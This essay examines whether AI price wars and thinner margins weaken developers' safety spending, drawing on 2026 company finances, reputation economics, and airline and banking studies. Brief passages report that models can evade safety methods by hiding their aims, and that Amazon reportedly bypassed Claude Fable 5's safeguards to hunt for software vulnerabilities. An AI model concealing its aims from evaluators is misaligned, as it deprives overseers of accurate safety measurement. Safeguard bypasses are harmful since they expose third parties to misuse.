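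Compute took a larger share of the company's revenue in the third quarter than in the second, but the revenue left after paying for compute still rose by about $1.1 billion. Adjusted operating profit rose from roughly $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. A developer that sets its safety budget as a share of revenue or profit could have increased that budget even though its margin shrank.

### What the gross margin might be

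These ratios are not gross margins, because the compute costs they use include training. A jump in training spending could raise those costs without changing the profit on each token.

Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, gives Anthropic's 2025 gross margin as 40%. On revenue of $4.5 billion, that implies the company spent about $2.7 billion serving customers. It spent another $4.1 billion training models.

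The accounts for the first half of 2026 give only a wide range for Anthropic's gross margin. The company's total compute and infrastructure bill was $8.9 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. The compute used to serve customers can't have cost more than that, so the gross margin was at least 45%, provided that the company had no other large direct costs. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers would put the margin at 85%. But Kahn also reported $9.7 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for research and development, and the two figures together exceed the total bill by more than $3 billion, so at least one of them must include something besides compute.

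The same reasoning puts Anthropic's third-quarter gross margin at 42% or more, so it probably did not fall below its 2025 level. But it could have dropped sharply from the second quarter, or not at all.

### OpenAI and a listed Chinese developer

OpenAI entered the price war with less room to cut prices than Anthropic. *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, a comparison of the two companies' finances, puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33% and Anthropic's at 40%. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a similar margin for OpenAI, 30%, in the months when GPT-5 was its leading model. Muppidi reports in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that both companies had expected higher margins. OpenAI also spent far more than Anthropic on training, between $13 billion and $25 billion depending on what is counted.

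If a company with a 33% gross margin cuts prices by a third and its costs don't fall, it earns almost nothing on each sale. OpenAI's efficiency gains may have kept its margin from shrinking that much, but it has no public accounts that would confirm this. OpenAI doesn't appear to expect profits soon. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites a Financial Times report on a private presentation in which OpenAI projected that it would spend $278 billion more cash than it generated from 2026 to 2030.

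Chinese developers' finances have been easier to see since MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In its prospectus, MiniMax reported a gross margin of 12% for 2024 and 23% for the first nine months of 2025, when it lost $512 million on $53 million of revenue. Its margin rose in one of the world's most competitive AI markets, which is evidence that falling prices don't necessarily squeeze margins. But those figures predate the price cuts of 2026, and MiniMax sells consumer apps as well as tokens. Its gross profit for those nine months was also only about $12 million, far too little to pay for its research.

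### Fixed commitments and selling below cost

Contracts that developers have already signed could make later price wars harsher. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months of the end of September. It would need roughly $120 billion in revenue over those twelve months to keep compute at 58% of revenue, its share in the third quarter. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. Anthropic could reach $120 billion if growth continues, but Peterson points out that many large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts.

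If demand falls short, the developer still has to pay for the idle chips. Using them to serve one more customer costs little beyond electricity, so almost any price brings in more cash than leaving them idle. Like an airline with a half-empty plane, every developer in this position has a reason to cut prices well below the level that covers the full cost of the chips.

Competition law sets some limits on price cuts. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1993 *Brooke Group* decision requires plaintiffs alleging predatory pricing to show that a seller priced below an appropriate measure of cost and was likely to recoup its losses later. China's Price Law, in force since 1998, forbids selling below cost to drive out competitors or monopolize a market. In July 2025, as part of a wider campaign against price wars, China's planning commission and market regulator published draft amendments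 to clarify how officials identify such pricing.

The effect of a rule against below-cost pricing depends on which costs officials count. A token priced at 50 cents might cost 10 cents in electricity, 40 cents with chips included, and $1 with the model's training included as well. If the legal minimum is the cost of serving, a developer may sell at a gross margin of zero, which leaves nothing for training or safety tests. Limits on below-cost pricing therefore protect rivals from the most extreme price cuts but don't protect safety budgets.

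### Whether margins set safety budgets

Testing directly whether thinner margins reduce safety spending would require comparing the two over time, but no major developer publishes a safety budget that makes this possible. Nolan and Sacra report Anthropic's spending in detail but give no figure for safety. Dina gives $1.711 billion for all staff in the third quarter, without separating safety researchers' pay from other employees'. Epoch AI sorts companies' expenses into research compute, other compute, staffing and everything else, so safety work is spread across all four.

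OpenAI made the best-known public commitment in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team the following May, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its promised share. The shortfall came two years before the price war, while OpenAI was growing fast and raising billions of dollars, so a collapse in token prices did not cause it.

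Developers with large cash reserves can pay for testing from those reserves instead of current profit. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the middle of 2026 and still had $131 billion. It had about the same amount at the end of September. The four-point fall in its adjusted margin cost it about $680 million in the third quarter, or half a percent of that cash.

In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering had closed, alongside a private placement. The offering sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, since the preliminary prospectus provided for them to sell shares too. OpenAI depends more heavily on investors because its operations consume cash. Investors committed $122 billion in its March 2026 funding round, less than half the deficit it projects to 2030.

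In the short run, investors' cash lets the biggest developers fund safety work largely regardless of their margins. Margins matter more over several years, because investors supply that cash in expectation of future profits. Peterson calculated the revenue that would justify Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. If the company eventually turns 25% of its revenue into free cash flow, and investors require a 15% annual return, it needs $1.47 trillion of revenue in the tenth year. If it turns 40% into free cash flow, it needs $879 billion. In the first case, about three quarters of the valuation comes from cash that Anthropic would earn after year ten. A price war that convinced investors margins would stay low could therefore cut off funding well before developers ran out of cash.

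Small developers with little cash are the most exposed to that. For a company in MiniMax's position, with gross profit of $12 million and losses of half a billion dollars, a bad funding year could force cuts everywhere, and safety work that no customer asks for would be easy to cut first. This is a prediction based on those figures, and no one has shown that it has happened.

At the large developers, safety work competes mainly with other research for chips and skilled people. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company plans to use AI to speed up AI research and expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this has a reason to put every spare chip into making models more capable, however wide its margins are. Anthropic's written safety policy counters this incentive by adding safety requirements when AI-driven acceleration of research reaches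 a threshold. Rijo reports that Anthropic expects it may reach that threshold "imminently". The threshold depends on what the models can do, so a fall in margins would not relax it.

Thinner margins can make some safety measures cheaper. Suppose a developer has sold all its capacity and earns $10 from customers for each hour on a chip. If it uses an hour for safety research instead, it gives up $10 of revenue. If price cuts reduce the hour's earnings to $5, the same research costs it only $5 in lost sales, though the developer also has less money overall.

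Lower margins also reduce the profit a developer loses by turning away dangerous customers. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to Sacra. Some of those customers broke rules that have nothing to do with safety. Removing all of them would have cost Anthropic $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion in gross profit at a gross margin of 60%, and a third as much at 20%. However, a company that has to show investors fast growth may care more about the lost revenue than the lost profit, and the lost revenue is the same at either margin.

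## Thin margins and the incentive to protect a reputation

The largest developers can use their cash reserves to pay for safety work during a price war, but they still need a reason to do it. One commercial reason is to protect their reputation. Customers who discover that a company has cut quality may stop buying, and the company then loses the profit on those sales. Because that loss is smaller when margins are thin, falling margins could weaken the incentive even at a company with plenty of money.

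### How much profit keeps a firm honest

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when reputation alone will make a firm keep its promises. They assume that customers can't judge quality before they buy, no court enforces promises about it, and managers care only about money. They also assume that customers learn the quality after buying and tell one another at once. A firm that sells poor goods as high-quality ones therefore loses all its later sales of high-quality goods.

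Even this severe punishment fails in an ordinary competitive market. Competition drives the price down to average cost, so an honest firm earns only a normal return. A firm that secretly switches to cheaper production makes an extra profit for one period, and when its customers leave, it gives up future extra profits of zero. Every firm would cheat, customers would expect it, and they would pay only for the lowest quality. High quality survives only if its price stays above cost. In the model, a firm stays honest if

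honest profit per period ÷ r > profit from one period of cheating ÷ (1 + r)

where r is the interest rate per period. At 5%, cheating must bring in less than 21 times the honest profit. A higher price helps both kinds of firm, but the honest one collects the extra money in every period and the cheat collects it only once.

High profits should attract new firms that undercut the old ones. Klein and Leffler answer that customers distrust a price too low to keep a firm honest. Newcomers instead compete by spending money they can't get back, for example on advertising, until their overall return is normal. A firm's incentive to stay honest therefore depends on the gap between its price and the costs it could still avoid, so a company can report a loss and still have a lot to lose. An AI developer can't recover the cost of training a finished model, so its entire gross profit on that model is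 at stake. For GPT-5, that was roughly $450 million a month, based on figures from Sevilla and colleagues. The developer can still decide not to train future models, so the cost of developing them reduces what it would lose.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that decides each month whether to keep paying for a safety measure. On commercial grounds it keeps paying if

h × π ÷ (r + d − g) > s

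where

- π is its monthly profit above a normal return
- r is the monthly discount rate
- d is the rate at which price competition erodes the profit
- g is the rate at which growing volume adds to it
- h is the chance that customers discover a month's cut and leave
- s is what the developer saves by cutting for a month.

The present value of the reputation rent is π ÷ (r + d − g). This formula works only if r + d is larger than g, because no profit can outgrow the discount rate forever.

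In this example, a developer earns a profit of $100 million a month, has a discount rate of 1% a month, and is considering a safety measure that costs $20 million a month. The last column shows how likely discovery must be for the measure to pay for itself.

| What happens to the profit | r + d − g | Value of the reputation rent | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lasts forever | 1% | $10 billion | 0.2% a month |
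| It erodes 10% a month | 11% | $0.91 billion | 2.2% a month |
| It erodes 10% a month, but volume grows 6% a month | 5% | $2 billion | 1.0% a month |

If the profit on each unit falls 10% a month, it drops to less than a third of its starting level in a year. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen faster than that. Growth of 6% a month only doubles volume each year, so it recovers only a small part of the original $10 billion.

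The middle row describes a company that sells the same model all year. Developers that keep releasing better models lose less to erosion, and a customer who leaves over a scandal probably won't buy the next model either. A developer's reputation rent therefore depends more on what it can charge for its newest models than on the price of a fixed level of performance. The incentive to protect a reputation weakens most at companies that sell abilities many others already offer.

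A firm's incentive to protect its reputation also depends on the sales it expects in the future. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller price premium to stay honest. They also show that reputation no longer keeps a firm honest if everyone knows when it will stop selling. In its last period the firm has no later sales to lose, so it cheats. Customers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, which leaves the firm nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end does less damage, but it still lowers the value of a good reputation. If a developer sees a 4% chance each month that a rival will take its market for good, it should add 4 percentage points to its monthly discount rate. If that raises the rate from 1% to 5%, its lasting profit of $100 million a month is worth $2 billion instead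 of $10 billion.

### Why hidden quality needs a wider margin

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, calculated how far above cost the price has to be. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an earlier version of the article, gets the answer by comparing two plans. Let c(q) be the unit cost of good quality and c(q₀) the unit cost of the worst quality a firm may sell. A firm that cheats earns p − c(q₀) once and leaves the market. A firm that stays honest earns p − c(q) now and in every later period, which is worth (1 + r)/r times as much as one period's profit. Honesty pays if

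p ≥ c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

Entry then pushes the price down to exactly this level. New firms have no reputation, so at first they must sell good products at the price of the worst ones. The premium they earn later only equals the interest on that early loss.

The premium can be tiny when customers notice quality quickly. Suppose it costs $1 more per million tokens to serve a model carefully than carelessly. At an interest rate r of 1% a month, a premium of one cent per million tokens is enough to keep the developer careful. But Shapiro considers qualities that buyers may not observe even after buying, and gives safety features as an example. If customers notice poor quality with probability h in each period, the premium must be r/h times the cost difference. If the chance of noticing is 1% a month, the developer needs a premium of $1 per million tokens, and if it is 0.1%, the developer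 needs $10.

If a price war left a margin of 50 cents, developers would therefore still have enough incentive to maintain speed, accuracy and anything else customers notice within days, but not a safeguard whose absence is noticed only once in eight years. Thin margins are a much bigger problem for qualities whose absence is rarely noticed, and these include a good deal of AI safety work.

Legal minimum standards reduce the margin a firm needs, because they limit what it can save by cheating. If the law forces every developer to spend 80 cents of that extra dollar, a firm can save only 20 cents by cheating, and the margin it needs falls by 80%. Mandatory testing would therefore also make price competition less of a threat to the safety work that remains voluntary.

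### Harm that reputation doesn't cover

The theory's weakest point is its assumption that customers find out when a developer cuts back on safety. Even developers may not know how safe a model is. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its models now get around certain safety methods more easily, for instance by hiding their aims, and that it may therefore become less able to measure their alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Customers have less information than developers, so they have little chance of noticing when a developer shortens its safety tests.

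Customers also mainly punish harm to themselves. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the companies that use the same model to write software have lost nothing. Some may switch to another model on principle or for fear of bad publicity, but most have no commercial reason to pay to switch. In the formula, h is then close to zero even when the attack is widely known.

A developer's reputational loss is also limited to what its reputation is worth. If its reputation rent is $2 billion, that loss is at most $2 billion, whether the accident costs society $50 billion or $5 trillion. Insurance may not cover the difference. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

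Companies that run other people's models have even less incentive to invest in safety. Klein and Leffler describe independent shops that can save money by lowering the quality of a manufacturer's product, though they own no part of its brand. Customers blame the manufacturer, so the shop keeps most of the saving. Similarly, a company that hosts an open-weight model can leave out a safety filter to save computing power, and much of the blame for any resulting harm may fall on the model's developer.

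### Airlines: lower margins, somewhat more accidents

Airlines are a useful test because passengers can't see how well a company maintains its planes, while investigators record every accident. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose related each airline's accidents in a year to its operating margin the year before, so that the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low margin. Rose also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes, flying in Alaska and changes that affected the whole industry in a given year.

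An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with its own record in other years. The result therefore probably doesn't just reflect some airlines having managers who are better at both profits and safety.

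The estimated effect was two to three times the average for the smallest airlines in the sample, but there was no clear effect for the largest. Reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 show a similar pattern. One extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and about 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones, but slightly more at the largest. The accident figures are more reliable, because airlines have some discretion over which incidents they report.

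Later work mostly supports Rose. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* reviews two of the larger studies. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) examined 12 major and 18 regional American airlines from 1980 to 2002. They found a weakly significant link between higher profits and fewer accidents among the regional airlines, but no link among the majors. Dionne and colleagues (1997) studied 120 Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987 and found that higher margins went with more accidents among the smaller ones. Smaller airlines whose debts exceeded their assets also had more accidents, while those that spent more on maintenance had fewer, so a high margin may sometimes result from skimping on maintenance.

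Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, and each 10% deviation from the target in either direction was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident, BYU reported. One possible explanation is that managers are most tempted by a small saving when it decides whether they reach their target. If so, an airline's margin matters less than how far its profit is from what investors expect.

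*Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) compares airlines' safety records with the price of jet fuel, a source of pressure that no single airline controls. In monthly data for American airlines from 1990 to 2014, a 10% rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by 8% to 9% more accidents and serious incidents. Violations of workplace safety rules also increased, which suggests that managers were cutting corners. This design handles differences between airlines better than comparing their profits does. But the fuel result appears only at a lag of exactly three months, so it may be fragile. Accidents were also somewhat more common when the market was less concentrated, though this estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

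Together, these studies make it fairly likely that lower margins modestly increase accidents at small and medium-sized airlines. A four-point fall in margin, about what Anthropic had in the third quarter of 2026, would be associated with roughly 4% more accidents at the average airline in Rose's study.

### What happened when fares fell

Until 1978 the US government controlled airlines' fares and routes. After Congress ended those controls, competition lowered average fares and made discount tickets more common, and many people expected airlines to spend less on safety. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that the accident rate per million flights was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before, and that it closely followed the trend of earlier decades. The rate was slightly above that trend from 1987 to 1990, but that period is too short to mean much.

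The causes of accidents don't suggest hidden cuts either. If airlines had skimped on maintenance, equipment failures should have caused more accidents, but accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%, more than accidents overall. A study of 42 jet engines found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after 1978, yet engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of the earlier maintenance seems to have been unnecessary.

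Newly founded airlines are a possible exception. From 1979 to 1986, their passengers had a one in 870,000 risk of death per flight, compared with one in 11.8 million on established airlines. But the figure for new airlines comes from three fatal accidents at three of 19 companies, and most studies of all accidents, fatal or not, found that new airlines did no worse than established ones.

This record is consistent with Rose's estimate, because an effect of 7% would be hard to see against a fall of 54%, most of which probably came from better aircraft and other improvements across the industry. It also shows that a safety record can keep improving quickly while prices fall. But deregulation removed only the economic rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went on enforcing safety standards, and in 1978 it tightened them considerably for small commuter airlines. The death rate among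 commuter passengers then fell by more than half, mainly because equipment failure, pilot error and weather caused fewer accidents. No regulator inspects AI developers' work in comparable detail, so the experience of airlines may be too reassuring.

The evidence on crashes also casts doubt on the idea that margins matter because of reputation. In the theory, all customers abandon a firm that cheats. After 13 fatal accidents in the period following deregulation, the airlines involved lost on average 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, most of it within two months, and even this estimate is statistically weak. Savage cites a study of Taiwan that found a larger loss of 22% of monthly demand for about two and a half months, while other airlines lost 5%. If the developer in the earlier example lost 15% of one month's business, it would lose $15 million of profit, less than 1% of a reputation rent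 of $2 billion.

The evidence from share prices is similar. After crashes that investigators blamed on pilots, airlines lost about 2.3% of their market value in two days, and Rose attributes a third to a half of that loss to higher insurance premiums. Penalties this small can't explain much of the safety airlines provide.

A shortage of cash explains the pattern among airlines at least as well as reputation does. When profits fall, small companies have fewer ways to borrow, while large ones can keep paying for maintenance. Rose's data can't separate this explanation from reputation or from the approach of bankruptcy. If a shortage of cash is the cause, thin margins would probably matter more for smaller AI developers than for leading ones, which have billions in the bank and so resemble the large airlines, for which margins made no clear difference.

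### Banks: future profits and the temptation to gamble

Economists have studied the effect of competition on risk most closely in banking. Depositors with government insurance get their money back even if their bank fails, so they have little reason to care how it invests. AI customers are in a similar position when the harm falls on other people. A bank's charter value, the future profit it would lose if it failed, may still restrain it.

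Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that this restraint weakened when American states and the federal government let banks compete more freely. Keeley used data on large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and measured charter value as the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their book value. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital against losses. This is the weaker evidence for Keeley's argument, because a high share price raises both the ratio and the measure of capital. Banks with a higher ratio also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which means that the investors with money at risk considered them safer.

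Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, turned the idea into a formal model. A bank can invest prudently or choose a gamble that earns less on average but more if it succeeds. If the gamble fails, the bank closes and the insurer pays the depositors. The bank invests prudently if

extra profit from gambling now < chance that the gamble fails × value of future profits

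The same condition applies to the bank as to the developer, with the chance of failure replacing the chance of discovery. If a gamble has a one in ten chance of making the bank fail, and the bank's future profits are worth $1 billion, the bank will reject the gamble unless it adds at least $100 million. When banks compete for deposits by paying more interest, their future profits shrink and more gambles become attractive.

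The usual remedy is to make bank owners put more of their own money at risk. Hellmann and colleagues show that this gives owners more to lose, but because capital is expensive, it also lowers future profits and therefore the charter value. They conclude that regulators can do better by adding a ceiling on deposit interest, which limits price competition directly. The model implies that an expensive AI rule could similarly reduce the profits that give a developer reason to be careful about anything the rule doesn't cover. The effect should be small, however, if all developers face the same rule and can pass the cost on to customers.

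*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) reaches the opposite conclusion by including borrowers' choices in the model. In the model, a bank with little competition charges high interest on loans. Borrowers then keep less of the return from a safe project, so they switch to riskier ones that pay more when they succeed. More of them default, which makes the bank more likely to fail. Competition lowers loan rates, so borrowers take fewer risks and banks are safer.

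Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) later pointed out that lower loan rates also reduce a bank's income from borrowers who repay, which it uses to cover losses on those who don't. In their model, risk often falls as the first few competitors enter a concentrated market and then rises as competition becomes intense. Banking theory therefore doesn't support a general rule that competition makes firms reckless, since the effect depends on how customers respond to the price.

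The borrower who gambles because a loan is expensive has only a rough counterpart in AI, the customer who finds a carefully tested model too expensive and runs a cheap open-weight model without safeguards. If many customers do this, a lower price for the careful developer's model could reduce total harm even while it weakens that developer's incentive to invest in safety. How many would switch is unknown. Keeley's mechanism applies to AI with fewer special assumptions, since it requires only that a company has future profits it could lose.

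### Whether customers pay for AI safety

A developer's reputation for safety is worth protecting only if customers value safety. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, argued at a Wired magazine event in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI. She compared publishing a model's weaknesses to a carmaker publishing crash-test results.

Surveys give this some support. The investment firm Menlo Ventures questioned 600 American IT decision-makers in 2024. Among organizations that had changed models, 46% gave security and safety as a reason, compared with 44% for price and 42% for performance. But Menlo invests in Anthropic, and respondents can easily say that safety matters even if it had little effect on their decision. "Security and safety" is also very broad. An IT manager may take it to mean that the model won't leak company data, which is little evidence of demand for tests of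 whether it could help somebody build a weapon.

Buyers react to how a developer treats their data. Mowshowitz lists data retention on Anthropic's Fable models among the reasons for the company's weak third quarter, along with unpopular models and a strong release from OpenAI. A developer's concern for its reputation protects customers well on data handling, because they bear the harm themselves and can read the terms before buying.

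Customers on OpenRouter pay far more for closed models than for open-weight models of similar measured ability, and some of that premium may reflect trust. It may equally reflect better performance on real work, more reliable service or habit. The main pricing studies compare models by ability and cost rather than by safety, so they can't separate these explanations.

The premium customers pay for safer AI might stay small, judging by the airline industry. Savage notes that airlines almost never advertise better safety than their rivals, and that large airlines in the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records. Passengers couldn't recognize an unusually safe airline and so wouldn't pay more for it, though they may still recognize a notoriously bad one. If AI customers behave the same way, developers have a reason to avoid being the worst in the industry but little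 commercial reason to be much safer than average.

Anthropic's prospectus presents safety to investors largely as a source of risk. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business, and the company acknowledges that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan considers these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever made by a company going public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and mentioned existential risk only briefly. They differ because the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

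The clearest customer reaction to Anthropic's limits on use was negative. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

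A government with political motives is an unusual customer, and the refusal may have attracted other customers who approved of it. Daily sales on a marketplace such as OpenRouter would better measure what ordinary buyers want. Researchers could compare a developer's sales before and after a publicized safety failure, holding price and performance constant. They could also separate failures that hurt customers from failures that hurt only outsiders. If sales recover within two months, as they did for most airlines, reputation gives developers little reason to spend on safety, whatever their profit margins.

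## What a month of safety testing costs when prices fall

The main cost of delaying a model's release by a month for safety testing is lost sales, so a developer can fully fund its testers and still give them too little time. A model usually earns most when it is new, before rivals match it and its price falls. The faster prices fall, the larger the share of the model's total earnings that comes from its first month.

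### The share of profit a delay loses

Suppose a developer could start selling a model today. Its monthly profit starts at π₀ and erodes at a constant rate δ until a successor replaces it at date T, so profit at time t is

π₀e^(−δt)

Added up from today to T, this gives a lifetime profit of π₀(1 − e^(−δT))/δ. If the developer waits for a time d while rivals keep to their plans and T stays the same, it misses the profit from the first stretch of length d. That is a share of the lifetime profit equal to

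(1 − e^(−δd)) ÷ (1 − e^(−δT))

When δ is zero, the share is d/T. If profit falls fivefold a year, δ is ln(5)/12, or 0.134 a month, and a tenfold fall gives 0.192. The table shows the share of a model's lifetime profit lost to a one-month delay.

| Selling period | No erosion | Fivefold yearly fall | Tenfold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 months | 17% | 23% | 26% |
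| 3 months | 33% | 38% | 40% |

For a model that sells for six months, halving the selling period does more damage than even a tenfold yearly fall in profit.

These percentages can be misleading because price erosion hardly changes the loss in dollars. Take a model that starts at $100 million a month and sells for six months. Without erosion, it earns $600 million, and a month's delay loses $100 million. At the tenfold rate, it earns only $356 million, and the delay loses $91 million. So a developer that weighs lost dollars against the accidents it might prevent doesn't lose more by waiting when prices fall. Erosion instead weakens its incentive to invest in safety by shrinking the future profits that an accident would put at risk.

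The percentage matters more when the developer has a fixed cost to earn back. If the model cost $300 million to develop and prices hold steady, a month's delay reduces the surplus from $300 million to $200 million. If prices fall at the tenfold rate, the same delay turns a $56 million surplus into a $35 million loss. In theory, the developer should ignore the development cost when deciding whether to wait, because that money is already spent, but investors will probably consider it when deciding whether to fund the next model.

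Profit can also fall faster than price. Suppose a model sells for $10 per million tokens and costs $4 to serve, and the market price for its abilities falls fivefold per year. After one month the price is $8.74. If the serving cost stays at $4, gross profit per million tokens has dropped by 21%, from $6 to $4.74. With a serving cost of $7, the drop would be 42%, from $3 to $1.74. A developer with thin margins therefore has more reason to hurry, unless it can keep lowering the cost of a model after release, as OpenAI did with Luna.

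Growing sales, by contrast, make a month's delay less costly. If a model's monthly profit rises by 10% each month as more customers adopt it, missing the first month loses the developer 13% of six months' profit, compared with 17% if profit were constant. The published elasticity estimates are close to one, so lower prices alone would not produce growth like that, but an expanding market might.

### When waiting costs much less

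The formula assumes that rivals' progress doesn't depend on when the developer releases its model. Some erosion begins only at release, for instance when competitors use a new model's answers to train cheaper imitations. If all erosion began at release, and the successor were also delayed by a month, the developer would earn the same profit a month later and lose only the interest. At a discount rate of 1% a month, the delay would cost about $4 million for a model with a lifetime profit of $412 million (the six-month model at the fivefold rate), compared with $94 million under the formula's assumption.

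The same 1% applies to each later model that the delay pushes back. If a company's future profits are worth $10 billion, delaying all of them by a month costs it $100 million, even if it has no competitors.

A developer also keeps selling its old model while it tests the new one. If the old model would still earn $70 million that month and the new one $100 million, the delay costs $30 million. So the table probably overstates the loss for an established company releasing a modest upgrade. It is more accurate for a newcomer with nothing else to sell, or when a rival has just made the old model look poor.

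### What early sales are worth

Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, modeled an industry in which each firm's unit cost falls as its cumulative output grows. An early sale in such an industry can be worth more than the profit on it, because it also slightly lowers the cost of serving every later customer.

By a rough calculation, the second gain seems small for a large AI developer. Suppose it has served 100 trillion tokens and adds 10 trillion a month. If it loses a month of sales, its total after six months is 150 trillion tokens instead of 160 trillion. At a learning rate of 20%, its unit cost is then about 2% higher than it would have been. On a serving bill of $400 million a month, that is $8 million a month, and the gap narrows as the total grows. The real gap would be smaller, because most customers would keep using the old model while they waited, and the engineers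 would keep learning from it. Spence also considered learning that spills over from one firm to another, which would further reduce the gain from being first.

The larger danger for a developer that waits is that a rival's lead might reinforce itself. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) modeled two firms with differentiated products that compete for one buyer after another. Each sale lowers the winner's costs as it gains experience. If the firms care either very little or very much about future profit, the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and that likelihood keeps rising as its lead grows. But in some versions of the model neither result holds, so a learning curve doesn't guarantee that an early lead will grow.

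When leads keep growing this way, society gains, but both firms end up worse off than if neither could learn, because they compete so hard for early sales that customers receive most of the benefit. A developer that cuts its price to win customers now may therefore also be impatient with testing, for the same reason. Its motive to win them early may be stronger when AI customers build their work around one model, as many firms on OpenRouter do.

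### Releasing first and repairing later

Software companies face a similar choice between testing longer and repairing the product after release. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a vendor that can patch its product. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers install it or a million. A vendor that expects a large market can spread that cost over many copies, so it has a reason to release early with more bugs and invest more in repairs.

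In the model, a monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because it does not count all that customers gain from having the product sooner. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), an earlier version of the article, adds a competitor. The firm whose product customers value more then releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but spends more on patching.

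Cheaper AI fits this model fairly well. Lower prices enlarge the market, and a developer that runs its own AI model can add a filter for all customers at once. The conclusion that early release benefits society applies less well to AI. It depends on a patch arriving in time to prevent most of the damage, but someone who gets help with a biological weapon on the first day can still use that help after the patch. A developer that has published a model's weights also can't patch the copies other people already have.

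Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and then had to repair it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards to use the model to search for software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The company called the weakness narrow and said other public models gave as much help. It restored service on 1 July with a better system for blocking attempts to bypass the safeguards.

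The suspension lasted 19 days. Assuming equal daily profits, an extra week of testing before launch would have saved more profit than it lost only if it lowered the chance of such a suspension by more than 7/19, or 37 percentage points. Few tests predict a government's objections that well. The calculation leaves out any customers who left for good and any harm to other people.

### Shorter gaps between releases

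A month of waiting costs a developer a larger share of a model's profit when the model's successor arrives sooner. *The Release Clock* (2026) collected the dates of 67 flagship releases by seven developers from March 2023 to mid-July 2026. It counted models launched together on the same day as one release and left out image and video models. The table gives the average number of days between releases.

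| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |

The industry-wide figures overstate the change because more developers were releasing models by the end. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's own gaps still shrank by two thirds or more in two years. Google's gap widened in 2026, and Meta had released no new frontier language model since April 2025.

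When a company sells several lines of models, the gap between its releases is shorter than a model's selling period. By Woolf's dates, Claude Opus 5 was Anthropic's current Opus model for 60 days, although the company released other models during that time. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after only a week. If a model has two months at full price, a one-month delay eliminates half its profit even without erosion, provided its successor still arrives on schedule.

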